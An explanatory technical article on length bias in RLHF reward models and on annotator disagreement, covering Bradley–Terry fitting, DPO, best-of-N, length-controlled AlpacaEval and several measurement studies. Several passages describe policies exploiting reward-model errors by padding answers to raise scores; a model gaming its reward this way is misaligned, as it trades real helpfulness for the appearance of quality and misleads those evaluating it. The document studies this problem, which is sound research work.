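# Length bias in reward models, and preference learning when annotators disagree

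## How comparisons between answers become a reward

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number scoring how good the answer is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit the reward model to choices people have made between pairs of answers, then train a language model to write answers that score well. Researchers have studied two problems with this method for several years. First, reward models often give longer answers higher scores regardless of quality, which is called length bias. Second, the people making the choices disagree with one another, but the usual way of fitting a reward model treats their disagreement as noise around a single shared preference. The two problems overlap because people often disagree about how long an answer should be.

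*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, set the standard form of the recipe. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it between instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. He describes RLHF as mostly shaping style. Length is still a concern at this stage. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an off-the-shelf reward model and adds a penalty that grows linearly with the length of the answer.

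### From a choice to a score

MultiPref is a dataset of about 10,000 answer pairs that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed for disagreement among annotators in *Diverging Preferences*. In one pair, the prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One answer is 356 words long and gives a numbered list of factors to consider. The other is 53 words long and begins by saying that it depends on the person's own preference. Four annotators look at each pair in the dataset, and each reports which answer they prefer (or a tie) and whether the preference is significant or slight.

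Most reward models turn such choices into scores by way of the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write x for the prompt and r(x, y) for the reward of answer y. The model assumes that

P(long beats short) = σ(r(x, long) − r(x, short)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the long and short answers have equal rewards, the probability that the long one is preferred is 50%. This rises to 73% if the long answer's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2.

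Fitting the reward model means adjusting the rewards to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). Suppose the model puts the long necklace answer ahead by 1. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks that answer and 1.31 if the annotator picks the short one. The correction to the gap is also larger in the second case, because its size equals the probability the model had given to the rejected answer being picked. When several people judge the same pair, the corrections balance once the predicted probability matches the observed share of votes. If three out of four votes went to the long answer, the gap would settle at log 3, or about 1.1.

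Researchers usually build a reward model by replacing the layer of a language model that predicts the next word with a small linear layer that produces one number, the answer's score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, expresses this score as a weighted sum of features that the language model extracts from the prompt and answer. The fit then amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the features of two answers. Because the same weights score every answer, a vote on one prompt can affect the scores of answers to other prompts.

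The reward can also come to depend on length, because annotators record which answer they prefer but not why. The two necklace answers differ in length, layout, the number of considerations they cover, and how directly they respond. The regression gives weight to whichever features separate preferred answers from rejected ones across the whole dataset, and word count can be one of them.

### What the comparisons leave undetermined

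The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Adding 5 to the score of every possible answer to the necklace question therefore leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by some function f(x) of the prompt, and proves that equivalent reward functions predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal policy (the policy is the language model being trained).

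The comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Developers sometimes set the overall level by convention. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that answers written by its labelers averaged zero. Because such a shift is the same for every prompt, the differences between the prompts' constants remain whatever the fit happened to produce. If an answer about necklaces scores 12 and an answer about taxes scores 9, you can't tell from the scores which answer is better.

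The constant shared by all answers to a prompt can obscure whether a reward model favors length. When the *Rufus-Air* developers compared three public preference datasets as sources of prompts, the one with by far the longest answers also drew high positive scores for both answers in each pair. The reward model may have been rewarding length, or that dataset may contain prompts with high constants. Scores pooled over different prompts cannot separate these explanations, but comparing several answers to the same prompt cancels the constant.

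### Training on the score

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy, π, to earn a high reward without straying far from the model it started from, the reference model π_ref. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own answers. The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how much more probable the policy makes its answers than the reference model did (the average of log π/π_ref), and β sets its weight. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having it. The reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it learned from, and without a restraint the policy could collapse onto a handful of high-scoring replies. The standard algorithm for the job is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which samples answers, scores them and shifts the policy a little at a time.

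The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this expression into the objective. For each prompt it becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy has no influence on the first part, and the KL distance in the second is smallest, at zero, exactly when π equals π*.

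Each answer's new probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For the two necklace answers, the odds of long against short are the reference model's odds times exp(gap/β), where the gap is the long answer's reward minus the short answer's. Because the gap is divided by β, even a small gap can change the odds a lot when β is small.

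Suppose 55% of annotators choose the long answer, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2, and the reference model was equally likely to write either answer. Counting only these two answers, the optimal policy with β = 1 writes the long one 55% of the time, matching the annotators. The share rises to 88% with β = 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues use in most of their experiments, and to 98% with β = 0.05. A small β has the same effect if the gap comes from an error the reward model makes about long answers in general rather than from the annotators' view of the necklace answers.

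(Two cautions. The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, since only the ratio r/β appears in the solution: doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. And the formula describes a perfect optimiser, which PPO only approximates.)

### Two shortcuts: best-of-N and DPO

Best-of-N uses the reward model without training the policy. For each prompt, the developer samples N answers, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. If no two scores tie, that answer outscores a fresh sample from the same policy with probability N/(N + 1), which is 80% for four samples. The method takes more computation at the time of use, because the policy must generate N answers for each one it returns.

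Raising N acts much like lowering β because it increases both the reward and the distance from the reference model. Researchers usually estimate that distance as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes an example in which the gap between this formula and the true KL distance grows without bound. According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), best-of-N sampling gives practically the best win rate against the reference model that any policy could reach at the same KL distance. That makes it a convenient stand-in for full training, and Rafailov and colleagues used the best of 128 samples as a rough proxy for what PPO would achieve on a dialogue task. It doesn't protect against a faulty reward model, and Liu and colleagues point out that a larger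 N makes it easier to find answers that exploit the model's errors. If the score rises with length itself, the highest-scoring of 16 answers will tend to be one of the longer ones.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, keeps the training and drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the optimal policy and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

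The last term is expensive to compute, because Z(x) sums over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone. It is one of those per-prompt constants, and it cancels as soon as one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves an expression in which only the policy and the reference model appear:

−log σ(β log(π(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)) − β log(π(rejected|x)/π_ref(rejected|x))).

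The log-ratio β log(π/π_ref) serves as the reward. Each training step widens the margin of the chosen answer over the rejected one, relative to the reference model, and the step is largest where the policy currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. Training doesn't require sampling new answers or running reinforcement learning.

DPO therefore has the same objective as training a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it. The two methods would produce the same policy given enough data, a flexible enough policy and a correct Bradley–Terry model. Liu and colleagues review work showing how the results differ when those conditions fail. DPO still relies on the assumptions behind the reward model, and it has its own tendency to lengthen answers.

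### One reward for everybody

None of these formulas contains a symbol for the annotator. As Liu and colleagues point out, the standard model therefore assumes that all annotators share the same underlying preferences. It cannot represent a person who simply likes short answers. If three people choose the long necklace answer and one chooses the short one, then under the fitted model each of the four had a 25% chance of choosing the short answer.

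The InstructGPT data gave some support to the assumption that labelers share the same preferences. Labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The team also split its labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. To predict new labelers' choices almost as well, the models must have learned preferences that many of the labelers shared.

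An agreement rate of about 73% doesn't show whether the remaining disagreement was noise. The rate would be about the same if every pair had a reward gap of roughly 1.6 and every labeler chose at random with the same probabilities, or if labelers were unanimous on 45% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 55% because of firm preferences. Distinguishing these cases requires asking annotators for their reasons, or checking whether the person who picked the short necklace answer keeps picking short answers on other pairs. Zhang and colleagues examined cases of disagreement by hand and concluded that most came from individual taste, not mistakes.

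One common refinement gives each annotator a reliability parameter that multiplies the reward gap, so that careless annotators count for less. The model still assumes one true reward, so it treats an annotator who consistently prefers shorter answers than the others do as unreliable, rather than as someone with a different preference.

### Two problems in one pair of answers

Suppose a fitted reward model scores the long necklace answer well above the short one. Two different things might be wrong, and both could be wrong at once.

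A reward model may favour a longer answer simply because it is long. After training on many comparisons that longer answers won, the model adds reward for length itself, so padding a short answer with sentences no annotator would value could raise its score. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found on three datasets that rewards rose strongly with length and that training on those rewards produced longer answers. This length bonus should be removed because it reflects nobody's preference.

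The score may also be a fair summary of votes from people who want different things. Three of the four voters want the answer to go through the considerations, and the fourth wants two sentences. There is then no error to remove, and removing the effect of length from the reward would misrepresent all four, since they all care about length. A developer can represent the disagreement, for instance by predicting a spread of scores or fitting rewards to particular users, or settle it by a stated and defensible rule, such as following the majority or maximising average satisfaction. A developer who chooses no rule in effect still follows the majority, because training on a single reward with a small β gives nearly everyone the answer that the majority preferred.

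Both problems show up as a higher score for the longer answer, so a length penalty strong enough to cancel the spurious bonus may also override the three people's real preference for the 356-word answer.

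## Measuring length bias in data, reward models and trained models

Researchers can't observe length bias directly in ordinary answers, because length and quality change together, as they do in the two necklace answers. Instead, they look for it first in the annotators' choices, then in the reward model's scores, and finally in the trained policy's answers. In 2023 Singhal and colleagues tracked length through all three stages, using three datasets and Llama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta.

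### How often the longer answer wins

The simplest measurement, which needs no reward model, is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer is also the longer one. In WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. The figure was 59.6% for Stack, which holds 100,000 pairs of technical answers from the StackExchange forums and uses upvotes in place of annotators. It was 63.1% for RLCD, which holds 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies that no person judged. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, one of them under an added instruction, such as to be unhelpful.

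By comparison, the standard reward model picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time on WebGPT, 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD. Always picking the longer answer therefore achieves about half of the reward model's improvement over chance on WebGPT and Stack, and a little less than half on RLCD.

Counting how often the longer answer was preferred doesn't show why it was preferred. On a forum, the longer answer may come from the person who put in more effort, and readers may have voted for the effort rather than the length. A dataset can also have length biases even if the longer answer wins 50% of the time. If longer answers won on history questions and lost on requests for a name or a date, the two effects could cancel in the total, and a reward model could still learn both.

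### Correlation within a prompt and across prompts

To see how far a reward model's scores depend on length, researchers sample several answers and correlate their lengths with their rewards. The result depends heavily on which answers they put together. A pooled correlation takes all answers to all prompts at once. A within-prompt correlation compares only answers to the same prompt, and researchers then average it over the prompts. In this invented example the two disagree:

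| Prompt | Shortest answer | Middle answer | Longest answer | Correlation within the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold or silver for a gift? | 50 words, reward 3 | 100 words, reward 2 | 150 words, reward 1 | −1 |
| How does a mortgage work? | 250 words, reward 7 | 300 words, reward 6 | 350 words, reward 5 | −1 |

Pooling all six answers gives a correlation of +0.71 between length and reward, because the mortgage question draws longer answers and the constant that all its answers share also happens to be higher. Best-of-N would still return the shortest answer every time, although the pooled figure makes this reward model look as if it favours long answers.

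The two measures differ widely in practice. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used five reward models to score 64 answers to each of 512 user instructions. Ignoring the sign, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.32 when they pooled the answers and 0.10 within prompts. The within-prompt figure is the relevant one for training, because the optimal policy depends only on reward differences between answers to the same prompt.

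Singhal and colleagues used the within-prompt version, with eight answers per prompt, and found correlations of 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, which prompt constants can't explain. At 0.72, a linear function of length would account for about half of the variation in reward among the answers to a prompt. This dependence is strong given that the WebGPT training data favoured the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. Singhal and colleagues trace it to a small set of easy, length-biased pairs.

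The correlation between length and reward still doesn't control for quality. If a policy's longer samples are also more complete, a reward model with no length bias would show a positive correlation. The correlation also depends on which policy wrote the answers. When all the samples are nearly the same length, other differences between them will dominate the scores.

### Lengthening an answer on purpose

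An experiment can get around this by changing the length of an answer, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the score changes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested length and four other features this way, including jargon and vagueness. For length, they took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, and had GPT-4o answer each one. GPT-4o was then instructed to make each answer longer without changing anything else, and it rewrote the longer version to make it shorter again.

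The test compares the two rewrites and does not use the original answer. Rewriting can change things other than length, such as making the style smoother, and a reward model might respond to those changes. When both answers are rewrites, both have the same side effects of rewriting.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then computed two quantities. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the longer answer higher. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority choose differently:

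skew = (1/N) Σ 1[Δs_i > 0], miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |1[Δs_i > 0] − h_i|,

where Δs_i is the reward of the longer answer minus the reward of the shorter one, and h_i is 1 if the majority chose the longer answer and 0 if it chose the shorter. The target for skew is whatever rate people show on the same pairs, which need not be 50%.

Four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons, scored the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time on average, while the human majority preferred the longer answer 33.7% of the time. This gap means that the reward models went against the majority on at least 26% of pairs on average. Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the same test on three large language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The judges differed most from people on length and vagueness.

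This is better evidence of bias than any correlation, but the human data are weak. After the researchers dropped ties and fully split votes, 89 pairs remained, so the 33.7% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The annotators also agreed less about length than about any other feature. Their agreement rate was 71.9%, on a scale where a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, which means that only about one pair in six had a unanimous vote. Taking the majority of three votes also exaggerates a mild preference. If each annotator independently picked the longer answer 39% of the time, the majority would favor it in only 34% of pairs.

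The rewrites don't hold content entirely fixed either. In the paper's example, the longer version of a short sentence on the benefits of exercise adds jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol. Some readers would count those details as information and others as clutter. Skew also records only which answer scored higher, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 5, although they would affect the policy very differently.

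### Reward gains at equal length

A biased reward model does harm through the policy trained with it. After PPO training, Llama-7B's answers on WebGPT grew from an average of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230, and their average reward also rose. Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the increase in reward would have remained if the answers had stayed the same length.

They sorted the answers of the starting model and the trained policy into length bands 20 tokens wide. They subtracted the starting model's average reward from the trained policy's in each band, then averaged the differences, weighting each band by its number of answers. Suppose the starting model scores 0 on its 100-token answers and 1 on its 200-token answers, and writes mostly short ones. A policy that scores the same at each length but writes only 200-token answers will show a gain of nearly 1 overall and zero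 within the bands.

The table shows the results and the win rates against the starting model on 500 test prompts. AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for cheap evaluation, simulated the judges by prompting OpenAI models to act as a panel of 12 annotators.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
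| Share of the gain that remains within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after PPO on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after PPO on a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of 8 samples, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% for WebGPT is tentative because it rests on only a few length bands. The trained policy wrote so much more than the starting model that few bands held answers from both. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty, which kept the average length down to 120 tokens, the share rose to 15%. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had less to gain by writing more.

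The method also attributes to length the effects of anything that comes with longer answers. If a policy writes longer answers and fills the extra space with useful facts, the method counts the reward for those facts as part of the shift between length bands. So the other 98% on WebGPT is an upper bound on how much length itself contributed.

The length-only reward attacks the question from the other side. Singhal and colleagues threw away the learned reward model and trained the policy on

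R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|,

which is highest when an answer hits a target length L (156 tokens for WebGPT). This formula has no access to the content of the answer. The policy it produced nevertheless did about as well as one trained on human comparisons, at 56% against 58% on WebGPT, and was a point ahead on each of the other two datasets.

The simulated judges may well have a length bias, but it doesn't explain the whole result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples gave answers that averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The policy trained on the length-only reward wrote shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, and won 56%. Without the KL penalty, the average rose to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty helped. It discourages repetitive padding, which is improbable under the reference model, and so may push the policy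 to gain length by being more descriptive. The experiment still reflects badly on the learned reward models, because they were trained on thousands of comparisons and produced no measurable improvement over rewarding a target length.

### Length-controlled win rates

Win rates from a language-model judge are the usual way to compare finished models, and a length bias in the judge can distort them badly. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. For each pair, the judge gives a probability that the model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that asking a model for more detailed or more concise answers could change its win rate substantially. GPT-4 Turbo scores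 50% against itself by construction, but it scored 64.3% when also asked to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when asked to be concise while keeping all the necessary information.

Their remedy estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(m beats b on x) = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ).

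Here m is the model under test, b the baseline and x the instruction. The difference θ_m − θ_b represents the model's overall quality. In the length term, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers and s is its standard deviation. The tanh function flattens out for large values, so the tenth extra paragraph counts for much less than the first. The last term accounts for instructions that are hard for the baseline, with difficulty γ_x. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the resulting probabilities over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

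If a model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, with θ_m − θ_b = −0.4, φ = 1 and the instruction term ignored, the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76. The ordinary win rate is then σ(−0.4 + 0.76) = σ(0.36), or 59%. The length-controlled win rate, which leaves out the length term, is σ(−0.4), or 40%, so the model beats the baseline only because of the judge's length bias.

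The form of the regression keeps two convenient properties of a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of p into 100% − p. Dubois and colleagues also restrain φ slightly to stop developers from raising a model's score by cutting short every answer on which it does badly. Without this restraint, the regression would attribute those losses to shortness and discount them.

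With the control in place, the same three versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% (concise), 50% and 51.6% (detailed). An older GPT-4 version with shorter answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places on the leaderboard, while open models that had gone through RLHF fell the most. Dubois and colleagues took these drops as a sign that developers of open models had been exploiting the judge's bias. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That increase is based on 38 models, and a bootstrap test gave it a p-value of 0.07.

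The adjustment depends on the assumption that length is a nuisance. If a model's extra length consists of things users want to know, zeroing the length term removes credit the model earned. The concise version of GPT-4 Turbo still loses eight points after the correction. It may have left out something useful, or the regression may have removed too little of the bias, and we can't tell which from the win rates alone. Chatbot Arena is an imperfect check too, because its voters may also respond to surface features, as Dubois and colleagues acknowledge.

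The regression behind the length-controlled win rate learns one length effect for each model across all instructions. Fein and colleagues point out that such an adjustment may not hold when choosing among many answers to one prompt, because the effect of length can vary with the instruction. A good length-controlled win rate therefore doesn't show that the reward model used to train the policy is free of length bias.

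### Which way the bias runs now

The standard reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained favoured long answers on all three datasets. Fein and colleagues tested whether newer ones still do, using grade-school maths problems, where a solution can be made longer and remain correct. They had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model passes if it scores the correct solution above the incorrect one, and a model without length bias should pass equally often with the concise and the verbose version.

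One of the five reward models was an older model from the OpenAssistant project, built on the DeBERTa language model. The other four were recent models at or near the top of a public leaderboard. The table also shows each model's correlation between length and reward. These correlations are within prompts for two sets of sampled answers and pooled across prompts for RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers.

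| Reward model | Passes, concise correct answer | Passes, verbose correct answer | Within-prompt, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt, maths | Pooled, RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +0.17 | +0.30 | +0.61 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | +0.09 | −0.02 | +0.47 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | +0.07 | −0.01 | +0.30 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.06 | +0.03 | +0.37 |
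| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | +0.13 | +0.02 | +0.27 |

The DeBERTa model performs at chance when the two solutions are about equally long, so its 83.7% pass rate when the correct solution is verbose is almost entirely due to length. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their pass rates drop by 7.5 to 25 points when the correct solution gets longer. They still score the verbose correct solution higher in most pairs, but they score a wrong solution above it in 29% to 44%, compared with 15% to 25% when the correct solution is concise. Fein and colleagues attribute this bias to overcorrection, because the developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity.

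A penalty on padding can be reasonable. People also tended to prefer the shorter rewrite in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, though neither answer there was meant to be wrong. The small Llama model may also have introduced some mistakes while tripling the length of its solutions, in which case part of the drop would reflect worse answers.

The correlations don't support a general reversal. Within AlpacaEval prompts, three of the four newer models still give somewhat higher rewards to longer answers. On sampled maths solutions, their correlations are all close to zero. This may be because solutions to the same problem seldom differ in length as much as 171 and 477 words, and because some longer solutions contain steps that the shorter ones skip. The pooled correlations are all positive, but prompt constants can make them positive even without length bias.

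*PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) measured one of these models separately and found a similar pattern. It used Skywork-V2 Llama 8B to choose among five answers to each of 5,000 difficult prompts. The longest answer got the top score 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The chosen answers were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the correlation between length and score over all prompts was 0.31. Yin and colleagues conclude that length does not dominate the scores, which seems right, although the longest answer still came first more often than chance would predict. On expert-level questions, the longest answer may sometimes have deserved the top score.

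So the same reward model favours longer answers on open-ended prompts but disfavours longer correct solutions in maths. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested were trained on an earlier Skywork collection and favoured padded answers. Their questions were open-ended, so question type alone might explain the difference from the maths result, though a shift between generations of reward models would also fit. A developer who saw only the correlation of 0.31 and subtracted a length penalty from this model's scores would push even more of the verbose correct solutions below wrong ones.

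## Why reward models come to favour long answers

Annotators choose the longer of two answers only slightly more often than the shorter one. This slight preference can't by itself explain a policy whose answers double in length. A reward model can learn to rely on length more than the annotators did, and training a policy on its scores enlarges the effect. New labels won't help much if the reward model would learn to rely on length anyway, and training a policy on a reward model that reproduces the annotators' preference perfectly can still make its answers long-winded.

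### What longer answers offer annotators

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared preferred and rejected answers in four large collections and found that the preferred answers were longer on average in all of them. In Chatbot Arena, where people judge, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160, making the preferred answers 20% longer. The difference was 36% in AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges, but only 13% in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 also labelled. UltraFeedback had GPT-4 score helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, which may have reduced the influence of surface impressions. The wording of the task may therefore matter as much as whether the judge is a person or a model, although the collections also differ in their questions and answers.

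*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's choices with people's on pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer answer, but often picked the longer answer when they had chosen the shorter one. On a measure of this bias based on the difference between the two agreement rates, GPT-4 scored 0.33 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.43.

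Some difference would appear even between judges with identical tastes. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of pairs in a version of the same collection. If two judges each pick the longer answer 58% of the time, independently of each other, they agree on 58% of the pairs where the first judge picked the longer answer and on 42% of the rest, a difference of 0.16. The difference for GPT-4 was twice as large, so GPT-4 probably did favour length more than the people did.

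Part of the preference for longer answers is reasonable, because longer answers usually contain more information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split an answer's quality into two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that a judge will accept the answer, which depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by the answer's conditional entropy given the question, and it tends to grow with length. They hypothesise that quality rises with the sum of the two.

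In one experiment, GPT-4 answered questions under different instructions, then compared the results with its ordinary answers. Repeating an answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the repeated version won less than half the time. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost, although they contained about as much information as the ordinary answers. When the instructions changed only how much to cover, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. A prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic together raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70%.

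So this judge wasn't counting words, and length is a legitimate signal when the extra words carry information that the user wants. The experiments say less about how often that is the case. Desirability is by definition the judge's willingness to accept an answer, so almost any loss that information can't explain could count as low desirability. GPT-4 was also marking its own work. And information can be unwelcome. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the user asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer that deliberated for several hundred words, while people preferred a much shorter one. (People also differ among themselves about how much detail they want.)

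A reward model that had learned this judge's preferences exactly would score the triple copy below the original. If the model rewards word count itself, it must have learned to do so while training on the labels.

### Length is easy to learn

Two answers usually differ in length, and measuring that difference requires no understanding of the question. Working out whether an answer is correct, or suits the person asking, is much harder. Singhal and colleagues looked for the consequences by tracking individual training pairs over several passes through the data. For each pair, they recorded the reward model's confidence, defined as the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and averaged it over every pass except the first.

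Most pairs had confidence close to zero, meaning the reward model had barely learned to tell their two answers apart. Singhal and colleagues then sorted the pairs by confidence and calculated how often the preferred answer was the longer one at each level. This share rose steadily with confidence. It would have stayed about the same, around 56% for WebGPT, if the reward model had ignored length. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs the model got confidently right, while in those it got confidently wrong, the model had overwhelmingly scored a longer answer above the shorter one that people preferred. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

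The labels' overall preference for length doesn't fully explain why reward models favour long answers. Singhal and colleagues also discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference. On RLCD, the within-prompt correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The remaining correlation must have come from something else, such as other features that go along with length or types of question on which longer answers still tended to win.

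*A Long Way to Go* followed pairs that the reward model was training on. A policy, however, earns its reward on answers the reward model has never seen. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two situations with a quantity called counterfactual memorization:

memorization = P(correct | pair in the training data) − P(correct | pair held out),

where P(correct) is the average probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's actual choice. Suppose it gives that choice a probability of 0.9 after training on the pair, but reward models that never saw the pair give it 0.4. The memorization score is then 0.5. A score near zero can mean that the general rules the model learned already cover the pair, or that the model gets it wrong either way, so Verhoeven and colleagues also looked at the two probabilities separately.

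They trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the data, so that each pair was used to train 20 models and held out from the other five. They kept all of each person's pairs together so that no model could learn someone's tastes from some pairs and use them on the held-out ones. The PRISM dataset has 57,900 pairs from 1,400 people who talked to 21 language models. The COMMUNITY dataset has 137,000 pairs from 770 people, and the answers to any one message come from the same language model.

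To find out what made a pair easy or hard, Verhoeven and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the probabilities from 84 features of the answers, including their length and complexity, along with information about the people and models involved. The table gives the share of the variation the network explained on pairs set aside for testing.

| Quantity predicted | PRISM | COMMUNITY |
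|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right choice, pair in training data | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the right choice, pair held out | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Counterfactual memorization | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Length and complexity mattered more for held-out pairs than for training pairs. The reward models tended to get a pair right without having seen it when the preferred answer was the more complex one, but had to memorize the pair when it was the simpler one. In PRISM, the most heavily memorized pairs were ones in which people preferred a brief answer, sometimes a single word. The reward models had thus learned a general rule in favour of longer and more elaborate answers, and memorized the exceptions. Those exceptions don't help with new answers, so the models apply the general rule. High accuracy on the training data can therefore hide a length bias.

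The reward models also used shortcuts other than length. Apart from how strongly the person had preferred the answer, the strongest predictor of memorization in PRISM was which language model had written each answer. This suggests that the reward models had learned to recognise the styles of popular chatbots. The estimates are noisy because they rely on only five held-out models per pair, and the neural network finds associations, so it can't show that length caused a given prediction. The main reward models had only about a billion parameters, but a scaled-down experiment with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions.

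The two experiments also differ in how confident the reward models were. Verhoeven and colleagues' model gave the right choice a high probability on most pairs, whether or not it had trained on them, while the models in the earlier work had low confidence on most of theirs. Length played a similar role in both experiments, so length bias isn't just a symptom of a reward model failing to learn its data.

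### How few biased pairs it takes

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues measured how much biased data a reward model needs before it picks up a preference for formatting. They took pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every example that contained the format being tested, either lists or bold text. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They tested the reward model on 200 such pairs for each format, counting how often it scored the formatted answer higher.

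| Biased pairs added, relative to the base data | Formatted answer scores higher, lists | Formatted answer scores higher, bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

The base data came from a set of 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs, and for lists about 100 were enough to produce most of the effect. The two answers in each added pair differed only in formatting, so the reward model had no other way to tell them apart.

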